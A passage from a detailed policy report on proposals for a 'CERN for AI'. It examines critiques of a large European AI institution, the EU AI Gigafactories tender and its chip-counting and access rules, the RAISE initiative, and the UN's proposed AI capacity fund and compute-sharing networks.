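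CFG replies that general-purpose models already outperform specialised ones at finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing illness, and that Europe's preference for separate systems in each sector has therefore left it vulnerable. It would still build specialised models where they work better. It also agrees with Kemp about much of the problem, and proposes several programmes to look for alternatives to current methods. They disagree about compute. Juijn and colleagues call it a safe bet that any successful approach will need a great deal of compute, because performance has improved with scale across many kinds of model. That is good evidence about existing methods, but it is weaker for methods nobody has developed yet. If one of the alternatives needed little compute, much of the €25 billion would have been misspent, except for what the institution could recover by renting out its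 compute.

Others question whether Europe can afford it. In *Why an artificial intelligence moonshot for Europe is a bad idea*, Naudé argues against CLAIRE's request for €100 billion, but several of his objections also apply to a sum a third as large. He points out that Germany called a €17 billion collider at CERN unaffordable. He also thinks "trustworthy" is too vague a goal for anyone to know when the project has succeeded, so it could absorb public money indefinitely. He would rather Europe bought AI from abroad and set strict rules for imports, as it does with food and medicines. His claim that generative AI has few valuable uses relied on assessments from 2024 and is less convincing now.

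Juijn and colleagues concede part of the argument about money, saying that it would be unrealistic to take the sum from the existing EU budget and that new EU revenue would almost certainly not arrive in time. Their alternatives are joint borrowing, which the EU used to raise more than €700 billion during the pandemic, or a pool of EU, national and private money. The pandemic borrowing shows that the EU can borrow on this scale, but not that governments would agree to do it for AI. On imports, CFG answers that foreign suppliers could raise prices or withhold their models, and that regulation takes too long to steer such a fast-moving technology. Its answer on vagueness is weaker. Each programme would have its own measures of success and checkpoints, but the institution as a whole has no comparable test.

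A cheaper option is to make better use of EuroHPC. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's CSC computing centre, told Research Professional News in *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) that the EU should make the most of it "instead of reinventing the wheel". CFG had already argued that the AI Factories were too small and scattered for frontier work and had no targeted research strategy, but it has since moved some way towards Koski's position. In its submission to the Commission, it proposed that RAISE, a planned EU research body, should serve as the talent hub and use the public share of computing time at the AI Factories and Gigafactories. The hub could start work on rented machines, without waiting for 200,000 chips of its own.

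*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the most serious objection. It warns that the politically realistic version is one more laboratory trying to catch up with the leaders, which would do little for safety. In a reply below the essay, written with help from the AI model Claude, the author names CFG among those keeping the idea alive in Brussels and predicts that without a pause in AI development such a laboratory would remain two or three generations behind. The author believes that safety lacks enforcement more than research, and would prefer a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

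Reddel and Pataki reply that a public body would serve society rather than shareholders, and would therefore avoid many of the competitive pressures on private laboratories. Juijn and colleagues tell the EU not to try to beat American companies at their current approach. But the same authors want infrastructure on a par with those companies', a share of a market worth trillions of euros and dividends for the members. Petropoulos and colleagues also want the institution to be able one day to advance the world's most powerful AI systems. These aims encourage competition, and the 25 per cent floor protects only a minority of the work from them.

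### Limits in the design

Neither report assumes an external cap on training compute or asks governments to impose one. Juijn and colleagues planned for a world in which, by about 2030, the largest American cluster could train models with 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP, at least ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4.

CFG proposes only internal limits. The institution would write a Safety and Security Framework with capability thresholds that govern how it protects, releases and oversees its models. The framework would be modelled on the voluntary policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model that crossed a threshold in synthetic biology, for example, might require closer monitoring in use and stronger protection against theft. A separate Responsible Governance Plan would specify when rising capabilities called for new checks on the institution, such as wider security clearances.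 The members' board could refuse to approve a larger training run, but CFG names no capability at which training would have to stop.

An external cap on compute would affect the four programme areas unequally. If each chip in a GB200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, one campus of 40,000 units running at 40 per cent utilisation could perform more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per run would rule out jobs of that size, and therefore the largest scaling programmes, but most work on interpretability, applications and hardware could continue. The compute hubs, like any other large public cluster, would need an exemption from a strict limit on compute holdings.

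CFG says the institution should adopt any industry-wide safety standards that emerge, but it does not discuss a binding limit on compute. The proposed hardware programmes could still help to enforce one. CFG's submission on RAISE proposes chips with built-in location tracking and privacy-preserving monitoring of use, partly so that countries could verify compliance with future international agreements on AI.

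## What the European Union is building instead

In July 2024 von der Leyen promised a research body, the European AI Research Council. Hoos and Irgens quote her as saying at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". They add that the Commission has since called two programmes "akin to a CERN for AI". One is the AI Gigafactories, very large data centres that companies will build and run. The other is a plan for AI in science, which produced a small coordinating body called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). Like the earlier AI Factories, both programmes mainly offer computing time, and neither is a laboratory with its own researchers.

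### From AI Factories to Gigafactories

The AI Factories are EuroHPC supercomputers with AI chips and support staff. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of slides for potential bidders, lists 19 Factories in 16 countries, plus 13 "antennas" that connect users elsewhere to a Factory's machines. The total investment is €2.6 billion. Researchers apply for computing time through open calls, and start-ups and small companies get free support.

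The most powerful Factory is JUPITER in Germany, with the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips. If it ran a single job for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. EU governments consider that too little. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which gave EuroHPC the power to support Gigafactories, describes the best Factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models. By its estimate, the next generation of frontier models will need at least three to four times as many advanced chips. That multiple sets the minimum size of a Gigafactory at 75,000 H100-equivalents, or 100,000 for the larger ones.

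The Commission announced the plan in February 2025. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. In questions and answers for governments, EuroHPC JU said the formal call would open in February 2026 at the earliest. It opened the tender on 30 July.

### How the tender works

EuroHPC will choose up to seven consortia, and each must raise the money for a facility, build it in an EU country and run it. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides them into two lots by size.

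| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size, Phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size, Phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per project, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, Phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Power for computing, Phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
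| Current deadline | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The process has six steps:

1. National governments pledge money for one of the lots. Eighteen have signed a joint purchasing agreement with EuroHPC.
2. Consortia submit bids that cover both phases.
3. Independent experts assess the bids, and EuroHPC's Governing Board ranks them on quality, number of chips and price per chip-hour.
4. Each winner signs a framework contract lasting six and a half years, together with a first purchase contract. It then has up to 18 months to get its Phase 1 chips running.
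5. Once the site passes a technical audit, the public buyers start paying for computing time, and they continue for five years.
6. If the next EU budget provides the money, EuroHPC signs further contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand to full size.

A project may spread over several sites or countries, but one site must have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents by Phase 2. At their minimum full size, seven Gigafactories would have 600,000 in total. The Centre for Future Generations wanted more than that for a single institution, whose 200,000 GB200 units would equal more than 800,000 H100-equivalents.

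The contracts commit only the Phase 1 sums, which total €1 billion of EU money. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. National governments must at least match what the EU pays, which gives the figure of up to €10 billion of public money in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion.

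Press reports add the two sums together. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) calls the plan a €30 billion bid in its headline, though the article notes that only about €1 billion is committed. The combined figure is also misleading because the public money pays for computing time after a site opens, so the consortia have to finance all of the construction themselves and earn the public part back through sales.

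### How EuroHPC counts chips

The minimum sizes depend on how EuroHPC converts other chips into H100-equivalents. For any chip not on its own list, it scores each number format separately, combining the chip's arithmetic speed, C, with the speed at which memory can keep it supplied, M:

score = 1 ÷ (1/C + 1/M)

The slower of the two affects the result more. EuroHPC then takes a weighted average across the formats, with 40 per cent of the weight on the 32-bit and 16-bit formats and 60 per cent on the 8-bit and 4-bit formats. It divides that average by the H100's.

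The H100 scores zero for 4-bit arithmetic because it doesn't support it, which inflates the scores of newer chips that do. A chip that is twice as fast as the H100 in every format they share, and that also handles 4-bit floating-point numbers at double its own 8-bit speed, would count as about 2.8 H100-equivalents. A consortium could then reach 75,000 H100-equivalents with about 27,000 of these chips, which would match only about 53,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Developers do some training in the shorter formats, but they use them more for running finished models. A Gigafactory of the minimum size may therefore have much less training capacity than its official number suggests.

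### Postponed deadlines and the first bidders

Bids for both lots were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of low interest, because consortia assembling billions of euros have good reason to file late.

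In the second postponement, on 5 November, EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027. *EuroHPC JU's Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia (2026)* explains that governments needed time to finish their national budget procedures and submit financial commitments. At least some of the matching money was evidently not in place. Anyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid for either lot had to enter it again through a new link.

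Lot 2 closed on schedule on 3 December, and the number of bids was still not public two days later. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are taking part, so at least two of them will miss out if each backs a separate project. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at Sines, on its Atlantic coast, and EuroHPC would match that amount. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that German investors are interested but worried about bureaucracy.

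In the newest known bid, Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the computing companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy storage firm Skeleton plan to spread one Gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). All four countries signed up for Lot 1, so the consortium presumably has until February.

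If EuroHPC signs the first Lot 2 contracts early in 2027, as planned, the winners must have their Phase 1 chips running by about the second half of 2028.

### What the public gets for its money

The January regulation allows two forms of support. With an upfront grant, the EU would pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and EuroHPC would own the corresponding share for at least five years. With an *off-take contract*, public buyers promise to purchase computing time of equivalent value and pay in instalments as they receive it. EuroHPC at first meant to let each consortium choose, but the final tender offers only off-take contracts.

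In both cases the equipment cost includes chips, storage, networking, racks, cooling for the machines and essential software, but not the building. The EU's payment may not exceed 17 per cent of that cost or the fixed sum for the lot, whichever is lower.

Suppose a Lot 2 consortium spends €1.2 billion on Phase 1 equipment, or €30,000 for each of 40,000 H100-equivalents. Seventeen per cent of that would be €204 million, so the fixed ceiling of €200 million applies. The host country adds €200 million, so the public buyers together spend €400 million, a third of the equipment cost.

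The public would probably not receive a third of the machine. Over five years, 40,000 chips provide about 1.75 billion chip-hours. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, €400 million would buy 200 million of them, or 11 per cent, equivalent to about 4,600 chips running continuously. To get a third, the public would have to pay about €0.68 an hour, which would cover the operator's equipment but not electricity, buildings, staff or profit. EuroHPC expects large discounts in return for its long commitment, but probably not one that large.

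A grant might have secured more computing time than off-take, because the regulation makes access proportional to the contribution and leaves running costs to the consortium. A grant covering a third of the equipment cost would have brought a third of the hours. The advantage of off-take is that the public pays only for what works. EuroHPC's slides describe quarterly payments for services already delivered, so the consortium bears the risk of delays and failed construction.

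The 17 per cent rule also makes the €10 billion total look optimistic. To collect the full €1 billion of EU money over both phases, a Lot 2 project would need to spend €5.9 billion on equipment. EuroHPC estimates that an entire Gigafactory will cost "at least" €4–5 billion. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, gives the example of €4 billion in capital spending, 17 per cent of which is €680 million.

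Lockwood thinks the arrangement looks more like a subsidy to private companies than a traditional public resource. It is a subsidy if the government pays more than a competitive rate or buys computing time it can't use. If the government needs the time and pays a competitive rate, it is an ordinary customer, though its promise to keep buying for five years still helps the seller borrow.

Public buyers will receive a fixed mix of services at first. In Lot 2, 60 per cent of their computing time is for managed platforms where researchers and developers train or adapt models, with direct control of the hardware for experts who want it. The other 40 per cent is for ready-made services for public administrations and small businesses, such as access to models the operator hosts. Lot 1 splits the time equally between the two. A large part of the time purchased will therefore go to using existing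 AI models.

A frontier training run would be possible but awkward. Using all 40,000 chips for 90 days would take 86 million chip-hours, over 40% of the five-year supply in the example, and yield about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The operator only has to make its best efforts to clear the machine for such a job, by mutual agreement and around its other customers' work.

### Who may use the machines

EuroHPC's Governing Board, on which the Commission and the participating states sit, sets the rules for the EU's share. Users must live or be based in a member state or in a country associated with one of three EU funding programmes, such as the United Kingdom. Access is free for:

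- public bodies, including public universities
- companies working on research that certain EU programmes fund or have awarded a quality label
- small and growing companies, for their own innovation

The board must also reserve capacity for EU-funded research projects. It may give free computing time to projects, chosen through an EU-wide competition, that develop open frontier models, provided that public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe can use the results. This is the part of the plan closest to LAION's petition, but the regulation doesn't require the board to offer the free time or set aside a number of hours for it.

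National governments allocate their own shares. France has pledged €100 million for computing capacity, which it intends for public administrations, including research and hospitals. A government that doesn't host a Gigafactory may buy time from one elsewhere. According to the June slides, which EuroHPC labelled preliminary, public buyers may also resell their hours.

The operator may sell the remaining capacity, which in the example is almost nine tenths of the machine. Its customers can include *hyperscalers*, large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which may rent a block of chips and use it to sell services to their own clients. Operators must screen all users of the site, including a hyperscaler's clients. Customers from outside the EU must meet the same eligibility conditions as bidders. The list of eligible countries includes the United States, India and the United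 Arab Emirates but not China or Russia.

Each Gigafactory will have a public governance body, with one representative from the Commission and one from each paying government. A Gigafactory will need the body's consent to change ownership, significantly change its purpose, or give access to a foreign customer who might threaten the EU's interests. The consortium handles day-to-day management, and the governance body has no research programme to direct.

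### The dispute over sovereignty

The Commission presents the Gigafactories as a way to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. In a March 2026 letter, the European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, offered to help EuroHPC and the Commission design a selection process that "delivers on the promise of a truly European AI infrastructure".

The tender that followed leaves plenty of room for companies from outside Europe. Hyperscalers may act as "anchor customers", large early buyers whose contracts make a project viable, and the EU's sovereignty conditions need not apply to the services they run there. A consortium that starts with a few big customers must present a timetable for reaching more of the European market, but the tender reserves no fixed share for European companies beyond what governments buy.

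Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the companies with enough demand to fill a Gigafactory are likely to be the ones whose dominance the policy is meant to reduce. Data centre operators in Europe often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts bring a faster return. Open Future also questions whether European users will want this kind and scale of computing. Once the sites exist, they will shift European AI development towards methods that need them.

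EuroHPC's rules require a company under European control to lead each consortium. Qualified staff working for the lead company or the host must run the critical systems from within the EU, and operational data must stay there. Within four years of opening, the site should run on European-controlled software. These rules would make it harder for a foreign government to access the data or switch off the machines, but they would not stop foreign companies from using most of the chips.

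The chips will remain American, as Stan points out. Bidders may propose European processors for Phase 2, but only where they judge them good enough. According to the slides, a consortium that buys American processors must ensure compliance with any US restrictions on their use. This is hard to reconcile with the tender's requirement that sites be immune to interference under foreign law, because the US government could influence who uses a Gigafactory without gaining access to it.

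### RAISE

RAISE comes closest to the research council of 2024. In October 2025, EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) described it as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". The Commission launched it as a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches RAISE to promote use of artificial intelligence in science* puts its funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, at €107 million. BayFOR's *EU launches pilot phase for “RAISE”* lists €75 million for networks of excellence and doctoral programmes and €3 million for a project to coordinate the work. BayFOR also mentions a plan to double Horizon Europe's spending on AI to more than €3 billion a year, but that money would go to research projects across the programme.

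The largest sum, €600 million from Horizon Europe, is separate and is meant to pay for scientists' access to the Gigafactories, which don't exist yet. The Commission has expressed RAISE's computing share in euros, not as a percentage of any machine. At the assumed €2 an hour, the €600 million would buy 300 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 6,800 H100s running for five years. If it counts towards the €1 billion in the tender, scientists would have a claim on more than half of the EU's initial purchase.

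RAISE has meanwhile acquired some of the visible features of an institution. On 31 August 2026, ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) described it as still in its pilot phase and recruiting scientists to help steer it. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) reports the launch on 15 October of a single entry point where researchers can look for data, computing power and expertise. At a summit in Dublin, the Commission invited companies and foundations to contribute in kind, with models, computing time, data or training. Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

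RAISE is closer to the distributed institute that the Commission's scientific advisers proposed in 2024 than to CERN. It links existing researchers with resources that other bodies own. Any expansion, like Phase 2 of the Gigafactories, depends on the 2028–2034 budget. The Commission says in *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* that it will work with governments, researchers and companies on RAISE's long-term governance and pooled resources. A treaty would have settled both at the outset.

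### CAIRNE's case against the name

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of taking over a widely supported idea and changing its meaning. Their argument has three premises:

1. CERN succeeded because of six features, among them a founding treaty, independence from industry and concentration on one site.
2. An institution that borrows CERN's name should have those features.
3. The Gigafactories and the AI in science programme have almost none of them.

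They conclude that the Commission has not created a CERN for AI, despite its claims, and that a coalition of willing countries should set one up.

The third premise is largely correct. The Gigafactories are based on EU legislation instead of a treaty, and private consortia will run them for profit. The Commission and the governments that fund them send officials to the governance bodies, but no member country appoints a scientist. Four fifths of the EU money depends on a budget that the EU has not adopted. There will be up to seven projects, some with several sites, and they will not share staff. RAISE does a little better because its doctoral networks could move young scientists around Europe, but it also has no treaty, campus or secure long-term income.

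The first two premises are weaker. An institution may not need all six features, and the Commission could reply that it borrowed only the idea of pooling resources from CERN. It promised this in 2024, and the joint purchase of computing time does it to some extent.

The comparison is strained even by that narrower standard. The EU's half of the money comes from a common budget, but according to EuroHPC's slides, each national pledge must relate to one specific host country, and a government's obligation lapses if no project wins on its territory. Several governments may share the cost of one site, and eight of the 18 signatories joined Lot 1 as "contributing" countries. But the main payers expect a Gigafactory at home, whereas most of CERN's members pay for a laboratory in another country.

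The Commission favours industry-led sites for reasons of money and speed. EuroHPC argues that projects costing €4–5 billion each need a business model that can sustain them, and that a guaranteed public customer lowers the risk enough to attract private capital. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, calls access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity". Companies can also keep the machines busy by selling time that scientists don't need. EuroHPC planned to accept only bidders with recent experience of building and running AI data centres, but the June slides required only one facility of at least 5 megawatts, compared with the 120 or 150 megawatts that a full Gigafactory needs.

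This is a reasonable way to get a great many chips without paying for all of them. Hoos and Irgens are asking who should decide what the chips are used for. A consortium that has borrowed billions must give priority to paying customers, and the public buyers will divide their computing hours among thousands of unrelated users. Neither is responsible for choosing a hard scientific problem and working on it for a decade. A research institute could still do that with rented computing time, as the Centre for Future Generations has suggested for RAISE, but its budget for scientists would need to be several times larger than the pilot's.

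### Training runs without a limit

The tender's requirements on size, security and access do not limit the size of a training run. They set minimums for the number of chips, with explicitly no maximum, and award points for scale. The duty to try to free the machine for "exceptionally heavy workloads" is meant to let public users train large foundation models.

Gigafactories must comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may then continue training but has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Training on a Lot 2 site with 40,000 H100-equivalents would pass that threshold in about a week at 40 per cent utilisation.

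If governments turned the threshold into a cap on each run, the sites could still host smaller training jobs, adapt existing models and run them for customers, and they might stay profitable. But they would lose the official reason for their size, since the regulation justifies the 75,000 chips by the needs of the next frontier models. A strict limit on holdings would be worse for them, because most of each site's capacity would belong to a private company with a weak claim to an exemption.

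## United Nations recommendations and international compute-sharing networks

The computing time the EU buys will go to users in Europe and a few associated countries. Most other governments could not afford such a facility, and since 2023 the United Nations has been working on a plan to help them through a capacity fund and network.

The United Nations plan began with the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. They published an interim report that December and a final report in September 2024.

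### A "distributed CERN"

The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) argued that markets alone would not spread the benefits of AI. The Advisory Body wanted "federated access" to data, compute and talent, in which people in many countries use resources that stay with their separate owners. It thought CERN might offer lessons, and suggested a "distributed-CERN" for AI that would link different states and regions. It estimated that setting up joint research for people without access to AI tools would take 12 to 24 months. It did not yet propose an institution or a budget.

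The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) also uses the phrase, but with more reservations about the comparison. The body's members considered CERN a good example of pooling money, talent and infrastructure, but thought AI needs "a more distributed approach" than experimental physics. They wanted the new network to stimulate national and regional centres, not to act "as a concentrator of hardware, talent and data". CAIRNE, by contrast, considers a single site essential.

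The members hardly explained why AI should be more distributed than physics. One possible reason is that physicists need the same collider, whereas a crop model for Kenya and a diagnostic tool for Nepal need different data and fairly modest machines. The clearer reason is political, as governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation and the members wanted steps that the UN could take within a year.

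### What the network and the fund would supply

Two of the final report's seven recommendations deal with compute. One is a capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres, and the other is a global fund for AI that would channel some of its money through that network. Both are meant to serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health, education and the environment.

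| | Capacity development network | Global fund for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Time on machines at the centres | Shared computing for training and adapting models |
| Data | Training data held at several centres | New datasets for development projects |
| Models | Shared models, and safe environments for testing them | A repository of models, and tools for testing them |
| Training | Online courses, fellowships and courses for officials | Donated training programmes |
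| Main users | Researchers and social entrepreneurs with local public-interest projects; public officials | AI developers in countries that lack compute and cannot afford to buy it |
| Channel | One or two centres in each region | Money and donated services, partly through the network |

Under the UN AI Advisory Body's proposal, a research team in a country with little compute would apply to a centre in a network, and a small AI office at UN headquarters could help find compute for the team. The body wanted to begin with existing institutions. It named the Swiss-led International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) and two centres that work with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

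The members hoped to use capacity that would otherwise go to waste, because supercomputers can lie idle and soon become outdated. They noted that many such machines are not designed for AI, that different makes of hardware are hard to link, and that urgent jobs such as weather forecasts must keep their priority. A visiting team running a crop model would therefore often have to wait.

The fund's aim is to "put a floor under the AI divide". The members thought a "relatively modest" fund could pay for a shared facility to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language, with users paying reasonable fees towards the running costs. They did not promise poor countries the computing power that even rich ones struggle to get. The fund would have an independent board with members from governments, companies, charities, civil society and UN agencies, and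 it would try to finance its first projects within six months of starting work.

As evidence of the need, the Advisory Body noted that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country. This is a weak measure, as the body acknowledged in a footnote, because most of those clusters lack the GPUs that advanced AI requires. The members also drew on an August 2024 survey in which about 70 experts rated 13 obstacles for poorer countries on a scale of one to five. Lack of compute scored 4.44, between poor technological and communications infrastructure (4.46) and difficulty in training people to develop new models (4.38). The scores are too close to rank these obstacles, but they are consistent with the members' view that compute is useless without talent and data.

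### Five tiers and up to $3 billion

In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. They did not create the proposed fund that year, but in paragraph 63 they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building that would take it into account. Guterres replied on 2 July 2025 with UN document A/79/966, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity.

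| Tier | Typical compute | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Very little, with unreliable power and internet | Hardly any; few experts and usually no national strategy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic machines in universities or government bodies | First trials in health, education and farming |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or mid-sized clusters | More systematic use, with some start-ups |
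| 3, "AI-enabled" | National platforms and advanced cloud services | Wide use in business and public services |
| 4, "AI developers" | Large domestic capacity | Training of foundation models and frontier research |

The tiers have no numerical thresholds, so placing a country in one requires judgement. They are mainly used to match countries with types of finance. Private lenders will rarely invest in tiers 0 and 1 because the returns are too low for the risk. Development banks and patient investors may become interested as a country moves up, and companies in tier 4 countries can often raise their own capital.

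Guterres would therefore direct the fund at tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. The goal would be to give each country a "minimum irreducible" capacity, which he defines as a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national AI strategy and international collaboration. A country at that level could test AI in its public services, write informed laws and take part in negotiations on AI. He expects the minimum to be similar in size everywhere at first, despite differences in population and wealth.

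He puts the initial commitment at $1 billion to $3 billion, which could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years and help some of them towards tier 2. The fund would close once it had met its goals. One of his models, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion a year, which is about the upper end of the AI fund's entire initial commitment.

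Other funding for AI in developing countries has been announced, including a $60 billion fund that an African summit resolved to set up in early 2025. But Guterres notes that several such announcements do not identify where the money will come from, and that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from them. He also proposes two measures that could work without a large fund: a forum where donors coordinate their spending, and a service that matches countries with donated expertise, datasets or *compute credits* (prepaid hours on a company's cloud).

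His evidence for donated training is thin. According to the United Nations, over 87 per cent of graduates of a German course for officials "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". No official implements a national strategy alone, so it is unclear what the percentage measures.

### What a tier 0 country might receive

Guterres gives no sum per country. The United Nations counts 92 vulnerable states, which are the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. Most tier 0 countries probably belong to this group. If all 92 took part and received equal shares, each would get roughly $11 million to $33 million.

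Take a country that receives $20 million over four years. If the fund followed the model of the Global Fund, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. National authorities and a local coordinating group draw up a plan. They would often have to write a national AI strategy too, since 84 per cent of the least developed countries had none in 2024.
2. An independent panel with AI expertise assesses the plan.
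3. The country sets up a national AI centre to train people, manage shared machines and find out what ministries, hospitals and farmers need.
4. The fund pays in instalments, each of which depends on a milestone, such as a number of people trained or a working trial in a health service.
5. By the end the country should have the features of tier 1, and a better chance of getting development loans for larger projects.

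If the centre spent a quarter of the money, $5 million, on compute, it could rent 2.5 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 an hour. That equals about 70 H100 chips running non-stop for four years. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

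A *token* is a word or part of a word. Training a small model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The country could train such a model more than 80 times, and adapting an existing open model would take far less compute. The country could therefore easily build the farming adviser in a local language.

On these assumptions, a new centre might struggle to use all the compute hours it had paid for, because Tier 0 countries have very few AI specialists and little structured data. The project's success would probably depend more on the other $15 million, for teachers, salaries, datasets and internet connections, than on compute.

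### Where the money could come from

Donations from governments and foundations would form the core of the fund. Since aid budgets are under pressure, Guterres adds several less usual sources.

Guterres suggests that large technology companies donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, and that cryptocurrency exchanges make similar donations. To raise $1 billion at these rates, the participating companies would need transactions worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion. He cites the airline ticket charge that finances Unitaid, a global health organisation, and has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would need more than seven years to raise its first $1 billion. It might take longer, because the contributions would be voluntary and companies could stop them at any time.

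*AI development bonds* would bring in money sooner. Donor governments would make legally binding promises to pay over many years, an institution such as the World Bank would sell bonds backed by those promises, and the fund could spend the proceeds immediately. Vaccine bonds of this type nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years. The pledges behind those bonds run for 10 to 20 years. A vaccinated child remains protected over that time, but the Centre for Future Generations put the average life of an AI chip at four years. Bonds would therefore suit buildings, power supplies and education better than chips.

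Creditors could also cancel debt if the debtor country agreed to spend an equivalent sum on AI capacity. A government that owes $20 million could invest that sum in its own AI centre instead of repaying it. This would free up money only if the government would otherwise have repaid the debt. It would also commit a poor country to spending money on AI that it might prefer to spend on schools or clinics.

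Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants, and public money could reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies. Guterres accepts that the second option will probably have to wait until a country reaches the minimum capacity, because investors need a return.

In August 2025 the General Assembly followed two of the Advisory Body's other recommendations and created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither distributes compute or grants. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the minister, Albert Rösti, argued there that AI governance must put people at the centre. The $1 billion to $3 billion was only a proposal, and it is unclear how much,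 if anything, donors have pledged since.

### ICAIN and the loan of supercomputers

ICAIN is the closest working example of the network the Advisory Body had in mind. Switzerland launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. ETH Zurich (2024) lists the founding members as the Swiss foreign ministry, the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, the Swiss and Finnish national computing centres, ELLIS and Data Science Africa, which trains and connects data scientists across the continent.

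The two computing centres gave ICAIN access to existing supercomputers, Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland, so it could start without raising money for one. Its founders hoped that other organisations would contribute computing power, money or expertise.

Researchers propose their own projects, and ICAIN lends them only resources that they could not otherwise get. Projects must make their results public and be transparent about their models and training data. The first joint project with Data Science Africa aimed to help farming withstand climate change. The founders planned to spend 2024 on pilot projects, rules and financing, and to have the organisation fully in place by 2025.

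ICAIN has since worked in Asia as well, through a partnership with the research programme AI Singapore that uses a Swiss-made language model to develop AI for Southeast Asia, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). AI Singapore gets a finished model, which may be worth more to it than computing time because adapting a good open model saves most of the cost of training one.

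The description of ICAIN's purpose has also broadened. At the launch, state secretary Alexandre Fasel worried that companies would develop products that people in low-income countries could not afford. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes ICAIN as an initiative for "trusted, sovereign and fit-for-purpose AI" that serves governments and international organisations as well as researchers. This could include a rich government that wants independence from American companies, whereas the original rule about resources that applicants could not otherwise get favoured poorer users.

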